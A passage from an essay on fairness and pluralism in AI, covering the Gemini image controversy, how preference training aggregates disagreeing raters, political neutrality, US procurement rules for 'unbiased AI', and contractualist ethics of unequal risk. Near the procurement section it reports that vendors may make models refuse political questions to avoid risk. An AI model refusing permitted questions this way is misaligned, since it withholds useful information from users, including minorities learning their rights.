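Six months later, on 28 August, Axios (2024) reported in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* that Google was bringing back images of people. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, they would return gradually over the following days, first for paying subscribers and only in English. The new version used Imagen 3, a more recent image model. Google said it had made technical improvements, expanded its tests and set clear principles for the product. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or very violent or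 sexual scenes. Google did not explain in the announcement what would now determine when Gemini varied the people it showed.

Albergotti attributes the affair to technical mistakes in the guardrails around the model, which Google could fix, rather than to bias. This seems right about the cause. Google's two aims do not conflict, since a system can vary the people it shows when a request doesn't specify them and follow the request when it does. Wang and colleagues found a related weakness in text models, which often got worse at recognizing relevant differences between groups when told to be unbiased.

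But Gemini's output was biased whatever the cause, as Pichai admitted. People who wanted a picture of a white family could not always get one, and black people probably gained nothing from being shown as Nazi soldiers. Even with better engineering, developers would still have to decide what mix of people to show when a user asks for "a doctor".

### Whether the costs are built in

Some corrections have helped one group with almost no harm to others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested one that needs no retraining. The researchers ran thousands of tweets and their standard English translations through a model and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. Then, as the model processed new text, they added a small amount of this difference at the four layers (successive steps of its computation) that most influenced its choice between dialects.

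In all six models, this made continuations match the user's dialect more often. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative. Speakers of standard English lost little, because the models remained largely as fluent in it as before. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model does not have.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a similar success with languages. The method trains only the parts of a model that several languages share when it handles harmful requests. The model became safer in less common languages and refused harmless requests about as rarely as before. Training on widely spoken languages alone worked less well, so safety improvements in English may not reach speakers of less common languages.

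The hiring results also suggest that a model can stop favoring one group without starting to favor the other. GPT-5.4 mini treated black and white names almost equally on average, and did the same for men and women. The theorems about conflicting fairness measures do not rule this out, because equal treatment in this test means only that the name makes no difference when the rest of the application is the same. The test does not show how the model treats groups whose real applications differ, for example because one group had less access to good schools.

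With output filters, the size of the cost depends heavily on how well the filter understands a group. Imagine a service that receives 10,000 messages in standard English and 1,000 in a minority dialect, and that 5% of each are abusive. Its filter catches 90% of the abuse in both. It wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages in standard English and 10% of those in the dialect:

| Filter for the dialect | Harmless dialect messages blocked | Abusive dialect messages let through |
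|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 of 950 | 5 of 50 |
| More lenient cutoff | 19 of 950 | 20 of 50 |
| Trained on more dialect | 19 of 950 | 5 of 50 |

The lenient cutoff reduces the share of harmless messages blocked to 2%, the same as in standard English, but lets 15 more abusive messages through. If dialect speakers mostly write to each other, they will receive most of these, so the filter's lower accuracy on their dialect harms them under either cutoff. A filter trained on more examples of the dialect, with labels from people who speak it, could reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, and would not disadvantage people who write standard English.

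Some side effects would remain, because the conflict between fairness measures applies to filters too, but the differences between groups become small as the filter improves. The large side effects in the studies of dialect and detoxification seem to result more from poor data and crude methods than from this conflict.

Better methods also don't settle what the people affected want. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which black users found it hurtful when a model corrected their dialect, but also wanted to choose when a model used it. A model that always replied in African American English to anyone who wrote in it would take that choice away. A setting that the user controls would probably suit more people than always correcting the dialect or always replying in it.

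## Whether one model can serve people who disagree

Developers can easily offer a dialect setting because one person's choice doesn't change anyone else's replies. Most of a chatbot's behaviour has no such setting. Developers train one model on the preferences of many people, and where those people disagree, the training method determines whose preferences the model follows.

### How training merges preferences

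Reward models usually learn to score responses from raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. The developer then trains the main model to produce responses with high scores. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. If 55% of people prefer response A to response B, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The formula does not represent groups with opposite views, so disagreement is treated as random error about a quality on which everyone agrees.

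In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) review what happens when people really do disagree. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, this training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to another response drawn at random.

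Suppose 100 people consider three policies for questions about a recreational drug: answer plainly, answer with a warning, or refuse. Sixty of them rank the policies answer, warn, refuse. The other forty rank them warn, refuse, answer. These are the shares who prefer each policy to each alternative:

| Policy | Over answering | Over warning | Over refusing | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
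| Warn | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The model learns to warn, although 60 people would prefer a plain answer. Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable, which helps the minority here. Critics object that Borda scoring also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Many developers reduce the raters' choices to a majority label before training. Answering plainly then wins both of its comparisons and ranks first. Whether the same 100 people get a model that warns therefore depends on a data-processing step that few engineers would consider a political choice.

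The ranking also depends on which responses the raters compare. If refusal had not been an option, answering would have beaten warning by 60 to 40. If the comparisons include four wordings of the plain answer instead of one, answering returns to first place, by 0.54 to 0.52. This could easily happen, because language models produce many near-copies of the same response. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer still has to define which responses count as similar.

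Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose A is worth 0.1 more than B to each of 60 people, and B is worth 1 more than A to each of 40 others. A wins the vote, but B would do far more good in total.

How much average benefit training can lose in this way depends on how reliably people choose what is better for them, which researchers express as a number, η. If benefits run from 0 to 1 and η is 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. In the worst case, when η is large, the best policy provides at least about η times as much average benefit as standard training. The known upper bound on this factor grows with η². No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a factor below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival, achieves that factor.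 Losses may be much smaller on ordinary data.

I know of no similar guarantee for minorities from such data. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first response. If each person makes one comparison, the votes split evenly, just as they would if nobody preferred either response. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

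Real reward models have a further weakness because they score all responses with one set of parameters. Parameters that fit most comparisons well can still misrank a pair, even if every rater agrees on it. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

The last stage of training can then make the model produce what a narrow majority prefers almost every time. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, and the model at first produces each equally often. Training multiplies the odds of A by e raised to the power β × 0.2, where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If β is 20, the odds become about 55 to 1, and the model produces A 98% of the time, even though 45% of people prefer B.

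Average scores can hide such losses. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) found in *MixDPO* that a small model trained in a standard way tended to fit the preferences of underrepresented education groups worse than the average suggested. Their method lets the strength of preferences vary between comparisons. In one dataset, it improved the average fit across groups without noticeably worsening the average across all comparisons. They tested it on only two small models.

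### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes there is no majority choice to follow. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the policies like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
| Group 2 | Warn | Answer | Refuse |
| Group 3 | Answer | Refuse | Warn |

Group 3 might find warnings condescending and would rather get no reply than a lecture. Groups 1 and 3 prefer refusing to warning, groups 1 and 2 prefer warning to answering, and groups 2 and 3 prefer answering to refusing. Whichever policy the developer picks, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. All three policies have a Borda score of 0.5, so small accidents in the data would decide what the model learns.

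The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that combine a finite number of people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, in which A must come above C if A is above B and B is above C. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
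- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- *No dictator*: no single person's preferences always decide the result.

A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking is always consistent and it has to violate one of the conditions. When training matches the Borda rule, the model violates independence. In the example with 100 people, including refusal changed the order of the other two policies. Independence seems a reasonable condition to give up, because 40 people preferring a refusal to a plain answer is a hint about how much they dislike the plain answer.

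The theorem does not imply that a trained model must treat some group badly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that such results typically describe the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings and produces one ranking for everyone. A developer can instead ask how strongly people care, offer several responses, or let the model behave differently for different users.

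### When everyone agrees on the scale

Cycles disappear if everyone's preferences have a single peak on the same scale of strictness, from answering through warning to refusing. Each person then has a favourite point on the scale and likes policies less the further they are from it in either direction. Group 3 breaks this pattern by preferring both ends to the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, when no one has such preferences, the median person's favourite policy beats or ties with every other policy in a majority vote. The median person is the one in the middle when people line up by their favourites.

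Suppose 100 people choose among five levels of strictness:

| Favourite level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 20 |

Level 3 beats level 2 by 55 to 45 and level 4 by 70 to 30, and it beats levels 1 and 5 by at least as much. The result is consistent, yet half the people get a policy two steps away from the one they want. They are dissatisfied because people want different policies and can have only one, not because of Arrow's theorem.

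Preference training may not even find the median preference. In the drug example, all 100 people have single-peaked preferences and the median person wants a plain answer, but a warning gets the highest Borda score.

### Offering several responses

One way to handle a cycle is to choose at random. If the model refuses, warns and answers with equal probability, no alternative can beat it in more than half of the comparisons on average. But users may reasonably object if chance decides whether they get information about a drug.

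A model can instead offer several responses and let the user choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves that a model can offer *k* responses such that, on average, at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of users like one of them at least as much as any single rival response. No method can guarantee a larger share in general. In the cycle, a model that offers a refusal and a warning satisfies groups 1 and 2 when the rival is a plain answer. Those groups make up two thirds of users, which matches the formula for two responses.

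Offering users several responses to choose from may add nothing if the model has had standard training. If 51% of people prefer A to B and these are the only options, Nash learning trains the model to always give A, so ten responses are ten copies of A. Cai and Zheng's method keeps the responses varied, but it still takes nine responses to guarantee a 90% chance that a user prefers one of them to a rival model's response, and 99 to guarantee a 99% chance. A user may also prefer a response to its rival and still think it is bad.

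Offering a choice of responses only settles disagreements about what people want for themselves. If group 1 wants the model to refuse because other people might misuse the answer, offering both the answer and a refusal doesn't address group 1's concern, because those people can still get the answer.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

*Pluralistic alignment* means training or designing a model to reflect people's differing values instead of one average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three versions and illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

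In *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the range of views that people hold, such as expanding the streets widely, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping current access. Models can readily answer this way. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) classified 99.3% of GPT-4o's replies to questions about political opinions as giving several reasonable viewpoints. It is harder to show that the list includes the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that compared a pluralistic aim with the views of a defined population. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of these examined coverage separately for countries or subgroups. A list can also become too long or give a poorly supported claim the same standing as a well-supported one.

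*Steerable pluralism* means the model adapts to a stated perspective. Someone might ask it to put people with limited mobility first when it discusses car-free streets. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model has represented the perspective faithfully, because it may be relying on a stereotype. In the rating studies, examples of a person's own judgements were a better guide than their demographic traits, which suggests that developers should rely on what users say they want.

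A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If 50% want to expand the streets widely, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, its answers should have the same proportions. A good overall match can hide large errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still gives the correct overall share of 50%. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but survey figures for smaller groups are less certain because they come from fewer respondents.

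Standard training tends to make a model favour the answer most raters prefer, which loses the spread of opinion among them. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that trains several reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters. Matching opinion is useful for simulating a survey but is a poor goal for factual questions. If a tenth of the population believes a medical myth, for example, a chatbot should not repeat it to a tenth of its users.

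### The limits of personalisation

Steering can be tailored to individual users. Training a separate model for each user would take too much data, so current methods use a handful of each user's choices to estimate a few numbers that describe them, then use those numbers to adapt a shared model. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to satisfying everyone, at least with the replies they themselves receive.

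Halpern and colleagues warn that it may also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls for limits on how far it should go. User satisfaction is a poor guide for setting those limits. According to research that Fisher and colleagues review, people prefer models that reinforce their own views, and a biased model can influence political decisions even when users know about the bias.

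Personalisation also doesn't help people who object to what a model does for somebody else. For example, a personalised chatbot can write jokes about a religious fast for a user who enjoys them. When the user posts the jokes online, members of the religion see them, and their own chatbot settings cannot prevent that. A limit that protects third parties has to apply to every user, so people who disagree about it still have to settle on one policy.

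### Political neutrality

Politics combines these problems. Users disagree about the answers, the answers can affect how other people vote, and both left and right may see a compromise as biased. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

Part of their case is philosophical. Moderate views are political positions too, so the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral. Silence can favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions. The other part is technical. Training data and raters introduce biases, and since a model's output is partly random, it can be neutral on average but biased in a particular reply.

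How much this proves depends on which kind of neutrality is meant. Dai and Xiao note that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. He considered neutrality of effect impossible because institutions always influence which views flourish. A chatbot with a billion users will shift some opinions whatever it says, but its developer can avoid trying to shift them in one direction. Even if no answer about abortion is neutral, a model can give a conservative and a liberal equally good help with a speech on it.

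Fisher and colleagues themselves recommend pursuing neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight approximations:

| Approximation | What the system or developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | Can confuse users or hint at a position |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
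| Output transparency | Takes a side and labels the bias | The biased answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Treats all users and similar topics alike | Prevents personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own bias | Reinforces existing views |
| System transparency | Documents the model's overall bias | Leaves the bias in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Lets people choose among differently biased systems | Depends on a varied market and informed users |

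Some kinds of neutrality are incompatible. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't also mirror each user's views. As with fairness measures, a developer has to decide which kind matters for a particular use.

Fisher and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1 on questions about US politics to see which approximations models use. They chose the desired behaviour for each type of question beforehand. They wanted a plain factual answer to questions about how to vote, and GPT-4o gave one 88.6% of the time. On political opinions, R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of replies, and Llama in 8%. GPT-4o refused all 30 harmful political requests, while R1 failed to refuse 83%.

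GPT-4o also labelled the replies, including its own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed with 75% of its labels. The large differences between the models are therefore more reliable than their ranking. All four models are now old.

Fisher and colleagues wanted direct responses to 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibits slavery and torture, but Claude presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided answering 16.7% of the time. Presenting both sides suits a question about tax rates much better than one about whether slavery is acceptable, but deciding which questions are still open is itself a political judgement.

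### The US order on "unbiased AI"

The US government made such judgements in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, which matches the Gemini affair.

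Under the neutrality principle, developers may build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Fisher and colleagues would call this "system transparency". But a vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem has to pay the costs of removing the model.

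The order also takes a political side, because it lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the DEI concepts it describes as distorting AI. Americans disagree about how far these explain racial inequality. If a model mentions systemic racism when asked about differences in wealth, one official could see this as a relevant explanation and another could see it as ideological dogma. The Brennan Center (2025), a US legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The effects could reach beyond government because federal agencies buy so much that their terms may influence the whole industry (GovExec, 2025).

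The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued detailed guidance in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It told agencies to request a model's acceptable use policy, summary documentation, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of vendors' own bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable.

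OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. A developer might ask for an essay arguing for stricter gun laws and another for looser ones, then compare their quality. This can reveal a model that helps one side and refuses the other. But a model that writes equally confident essays for and against the claim that humans are warming the climate passes the test while violating the truth-seeking principle. OMB does not say which pairs deserve equal treatment or how large a difference is acceptable, so a developer that tests its own model can largely choose its own standard.

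Contractors objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Many of those members resell models that other companies built.

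GSA issued a milder version at the end of September 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend their use at any time.

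Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still had concerns. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose models produce answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

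The Pentagon kept the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it told its purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them contract templates for enforcing the principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

A contractor who cannot tell what will count as ideological can easily reduce the risk by making the model decline political questions. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair and safe but not useful, and warn that it could prevent members of a minority from learning their rights.

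## When unequal risk between groups is acceptable

A chatbot that refuses to answer can harm someone who needed the answer, and a developer who releases no chatbot can harm many more people in the same way. Suppose a company has built a medical chatbot that a million people would use, 900,000 of them writing in a majority language and 100,000 in a minority language. At present, 10 in every 10,000 people in each group come to serious harm each year, for example because they see a doctor too late. The company can withhold the chatbot or release one of two versions. Version X gives excellent advice in the majority language but makes dangerous mistakes in the minority language. Version Y is equally safe in both languages, but less safe than X in the majority language.

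| Option | Majority: harms per 10,000 | Minority: harms per 10,000 | People harmed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 | 10 | 900 + 100 = 1,000 |
| Release X | 4 | 14 | 360 + 140 = 500 |
| Release Y | 8 | 8 | 720 + 80 = 800 |

If all the harms are equally serious, the majority does best with X and the minority with Y. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding which inequalities it can accept.

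### Fewest harms, or the worst-off first

A company that wants the least total harm releases X, which spares 300 people whom Y would harm. The best defence of minimising total harm is that each of those people counts as much as anyone else. But X also harms 40 more people in the minority than withholding does, and the majority's gain does not compensate them. As Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, critics object that adding up everyone's benefits and burdens treats people as if they were one entity. A patient may accept a painful operation for the sake of their own later health, but here the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

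If the company gives priority to the worst-off group, it releases Y, whose highest risk for any group is 8, compared with 10 for withholding and 14 for X. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) introduces this kind of reasoning with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent with a healthy child and a disabled one can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get special medical treatment. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city.

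But the disabled child is already worse off, whereas the two language groups start with the same risk. The worst-off individuals in the chatbot case are the people who come to serious harm, whatever their language, and X has the fewest of them. So giving priority to the worst-off favors Y only if the company applies it to the risks of groups, or if the minority is worse off in other ways. The priority must also be strong, because replacing X with Y spares 60 people in the minority and harms 360 more in the majority. Y is better only if a harm to a minority user counts more than six times as much as a harm to a majority user. John (2014) discusses the same tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*.

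### Equality and levelling down

Under strict equality, only the gap between the groups matters. X has a gap of 10, while Y and withholding both have none, so the rule ranks Y and withholding equally, even though Y spares 200 people, 20 of them in the minority. The best defence of strict equality is that inequality causes harms of its own. Parfit mentions conflict, envy and some people ending up in the power of others. But someone who objects only to these effects values equality as a means, whereas a strict egalitarian thinks inequality is bad in itself.

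Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is an argument against the belief that inequality is bad in itself. If that belief is true, removing inequality must be good in one way, even when nobody benefits. Blinding everyone who can see would then be an improvement in one way. In the chatbot case, the company could make X worse in the majority language until both groups faced a risk of 14. This version would harm 1,400 people a year, and a strict egalitarian would still have to prefer it to X.

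Most egalitarians also care about how well people live, so they would call this change worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can get the overall verdict right and still be wrong about what makes an outcome better. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection, because it relies heavily on an idea they can deny, that nothing makes an outcome better unless it is better for someone.

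Another response is that inequality is not bad in itself, but people sometimes have a duty to remove it. Parfit points out that this duty might apply only when removing the inequality benefits the people who are worse off. Someone who holds this view could replace X with Y but would have no reason to make X worse.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often level down without meaning to. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones. The developer can adjust it to label more of the uncertain black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, which is a worthwhile trade when a missed cancer can kill. If a gap remains when further changes would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still close it by relabelling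 some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no black patients.

Narrowing a gap between groups can worsen results for the better-off group because developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets an equality condition, and changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed the gap partly by worsening results for the better-off group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which doesn't show whether any group's results got worse.

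Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" to mean harming some people when this isn't necessary to benefit anyone else. Choosing Y over X fits this description if the company could instead run X in the majority language and Y in the minority one, an option missing from the table. The risks would then be 4 and 8, and 440 people would come to harm. Releasing Y to everyone would harm 360 more people without benefiting anyone. The choice between X and Y is a real dilemma only if the company can't use a different system for each language, for example because improving a model in one language makes it worse in the other.

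Levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued Benton County, Oregon, it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the law, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which gave black residents nothing and insulted them. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could lower a model's performance for an advantaged group to force improvements for others. Withholding X for a few months might be defensible on these grounds if it led to a better version.

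### Baselines and minimum levels

Another rule forbids any release that leaves a group worse off than before. It rules out X, because the minority's risk would rise from 10 to 14, and allows Y. The best defence of the rule is that the company can tell each group that it did not make others safer by putting that group at greater risk. But the rule can block large benefits to prevent tiny losses. A version with a risk of 1 for the majority and 10.1 for the minority would cut the number of people harmed from 1,000 to 191, but the rule would forbid it because one more person in the minority would be harmed.

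The rule's result also depends on which system is already on the market. If it is X, replacing it with Y would raise the majority's risk from 4 to 8, so the company would have to keep X.

Whether Y treats the groups equally depends on the baseline. Both groups gain 2 compared with withholding, but the majority falls 4 short of its best available option and the minority does not fall short of its own. Mashiat and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in services for homeless households.

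A minimum level of safety limits the risk that any group may face, without comparing groups. It protects small groups and doesn't reward anyone for making another group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend such limits for machine learning. On a standard income dataset, they raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the men's rate without lowering the men's, with some loss of accuracy.

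The main objection is that the result depends on where someone sets the limit:

| Highest risk allowed per 10,000 | Options that pass |
|---|---|
| 14 | Withholding, X and Y |
| 10 | Withholding and Y |
| 8 | Y |
| 7 | None |

With a limit of 14, the company may release X because it causes the least total harm. With a limit of 8, it must release Y. With a limit of 7, it can release neither, which results in the most people being harmed. The justification for a limit on releases therefore needs to account for the risk people already face.

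### Chances beforehand or the harm that results

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the choice depends on what the company could justify to each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrong acts are alike in that "they cannot be justified to others". Contractualists consider each person's complaint separately. In one of Scanlon's examples, rescuing a worker from painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room would interrupt a World Cup match. However many viewers there are, their combined annoyance does not outweigh his pain.

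Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. Johann Frick judges complaints by people's chances beforehand (*ex ante*), so a small risk of serious harm gives someone only a small complaint. Others judge complaints by the harm they expect to result (*ex post*). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the difference with Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

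The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, so Frick chooses it. An *ex post* contractualist chooses the first, because about 1,000 children would die with the second, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. Scanlon originally held the *ex post* view but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

If the company judges complaints by each user's risk before any harm occurs, it should release Y. A minority user's risk is 6 per 10,000 higher with X than with Y, while a majority user's is 4 per 10,000 higher with Y than with X. The minority user therefore has the stronger complaint, even though the majority is nine times as large. If Y did not exist, releasing X would be better than releasing nothing, because it would raise a minority user's risk by 4 per 10,000 but lower a majority user's by 6.

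If complaints are judged by the resulting harm, someone has an equally serious complaint under every option. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes a way to break such ties. Suppose speeding ambulances will kill one person, but two people will die if ambulances obey the normal traffic rules. The second of those two can object that their life is ignored unless it breaks the tie. Not all contractualists accept this argument. If the company does, it should release X, which harms the fewest people.

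But if X merely saves the majority time, no majority user could have as strong a complaint as a seriously injured minority user, and an *ex post* contractualist would reject X unless the company could compensate for the injuries. For harms between these extremes, *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) discusses partial aggregation, the view that many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but trivial harms never can.

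Frick's approach also makes the answer depend on what the company knows. If the company tested the chatbot only on all users together, it would find average risks of 5 for X, 8 for Y and 10 for withholding. If nobody knew that risk varied by language, X would seem to give every user the lowest risk. Once the company sorts the results by language, it should choose Y, although neither the chatbot nor its users have changed.

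Rüger raises a similar objection with a villain who will either kill one hostage, Zeta, or injure 25 others. On Frick's view, you should save Zeta if you can see that she is the one who would be killed. If opaque boxes hide who is who, you should let the villain kill her, because given what you know, that gives every hostage better prospects. Rüger cannot see why the boxes should matter. Frick does allow people to act in ignorance when finding out more would be too burdensome, but a company can easily sort test results by language.

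Steuwer proposes that people who are already certain to be harmed have a full complaint, even if nobody knows who they are. Suppose X always recommends a fatal dose of one drug in the minority language. The company cannot tell the people who will ask about that drug that they faced only a small risk, though it could if X's mistakes were random.

### Consent, opting out and compensation

The company could ask users to accept the risk, but minority users can't give meaningful consent unless they know the risk for their own group. A notice saying that X halves the risk of serious harm would be true on average but badly wrong for them.

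Letting minority users refuse X would help more. If they all declined it and kept the original risk of 10, the number of people harmed would fall from 500 to 460, and the majority would lose nothing. But people can only opt out of their own use, and a patient may not know that a doctor relied on the chatbot. Refusing also becomes riskier if clinics close their telephone advice lines because most patients have switched to the chatbot.

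Compensation can go only to people who are harmed or to everyone exposed to the risk. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. One scheme pays $500,000 to each victim. Another pays 50 cents to everyone under the flight path, whose risk of injury is one in a million. Before anyone is injured, both schemes are worth the same to someone who is neutral about risk, so an *ex ante* contractualist has no clear reason to prefer the first. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell the injured Jeb that 50 cents was all he was owed.

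At the same value per injury, the extra risk from X comes to $200 for each minority user, or $20 million in total. Paying the victims instead would be harder, because the company could not tell which of the 140 injured minority users would have been injured anyway. Paying all of them would cost $70 million. No payment makes up for a death. Endörfer adds that compensation does not excuse conduct that people can reject for other reasons, such as discrimination. Compensation would therefore not excuse a company that neglected the minority language out of contempt.

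### The people harmed by withholding

Withholding leaves 500 more people harmed than X does and 200 more than Y. Nobody can identify these people, and the news is unlikely to cover a patient whom a chatbot might have sent to hospital in time. A company worried about its reputation may therefore give them too little weight.

Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. In Parfit's example, a natural process will kill many people unless someone kills one person as a means of saving them, and many believe it would be wrong to kill the one. Releasing X is different because the minority's injuries are a side effect, not a means of helping the majority. But the company still causes those injuries, which is a reason to give them extra weight.

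The extra weight needed to justify withholding X depends on how many harms it prevents and how many it causes, which the table leaves out. Suppose X prevents 900 of the 1,000 existing harms and causes 400 new ones, leaving a total of 500. Withholding X is then better if a harm the company causes counts more than 2.25 times as much as one it allows. If X instead prevents 540 harms and causes 40, the total is still 500, but a caused harm would have to count more than 13.5 times as much.

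Y may cause some harms too, but none of the rules above ranks withholding Y above releasing it, and strict equality ranks the two options equally. To justify withholding both versions, a company needs to put great weight on the difference between causing and allowing harm, or have good reason to expect a better version soon.

### Past injustice

Suppose the chatbot is worse in the minority language because the state once banned that language from schools, so there is little text to train on. As Parfit notes, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has no reason to care how it arose. The philosopher Robert Nozick held instead that one cannot judge a distribution without knowing its history. On a view like his, the minority might have a claim to redress, but mainly against those who wronged it, and the company may not be one of them.

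The past also matters because of its present effects. Loi and Heitz use a definition of discrimination that depends partly on whether many acts of the same type leave a group worse off. One chatbot that works badly in a language may do limited damage, but if schools, banks and clinics all use such systems, the disadvantages add up.

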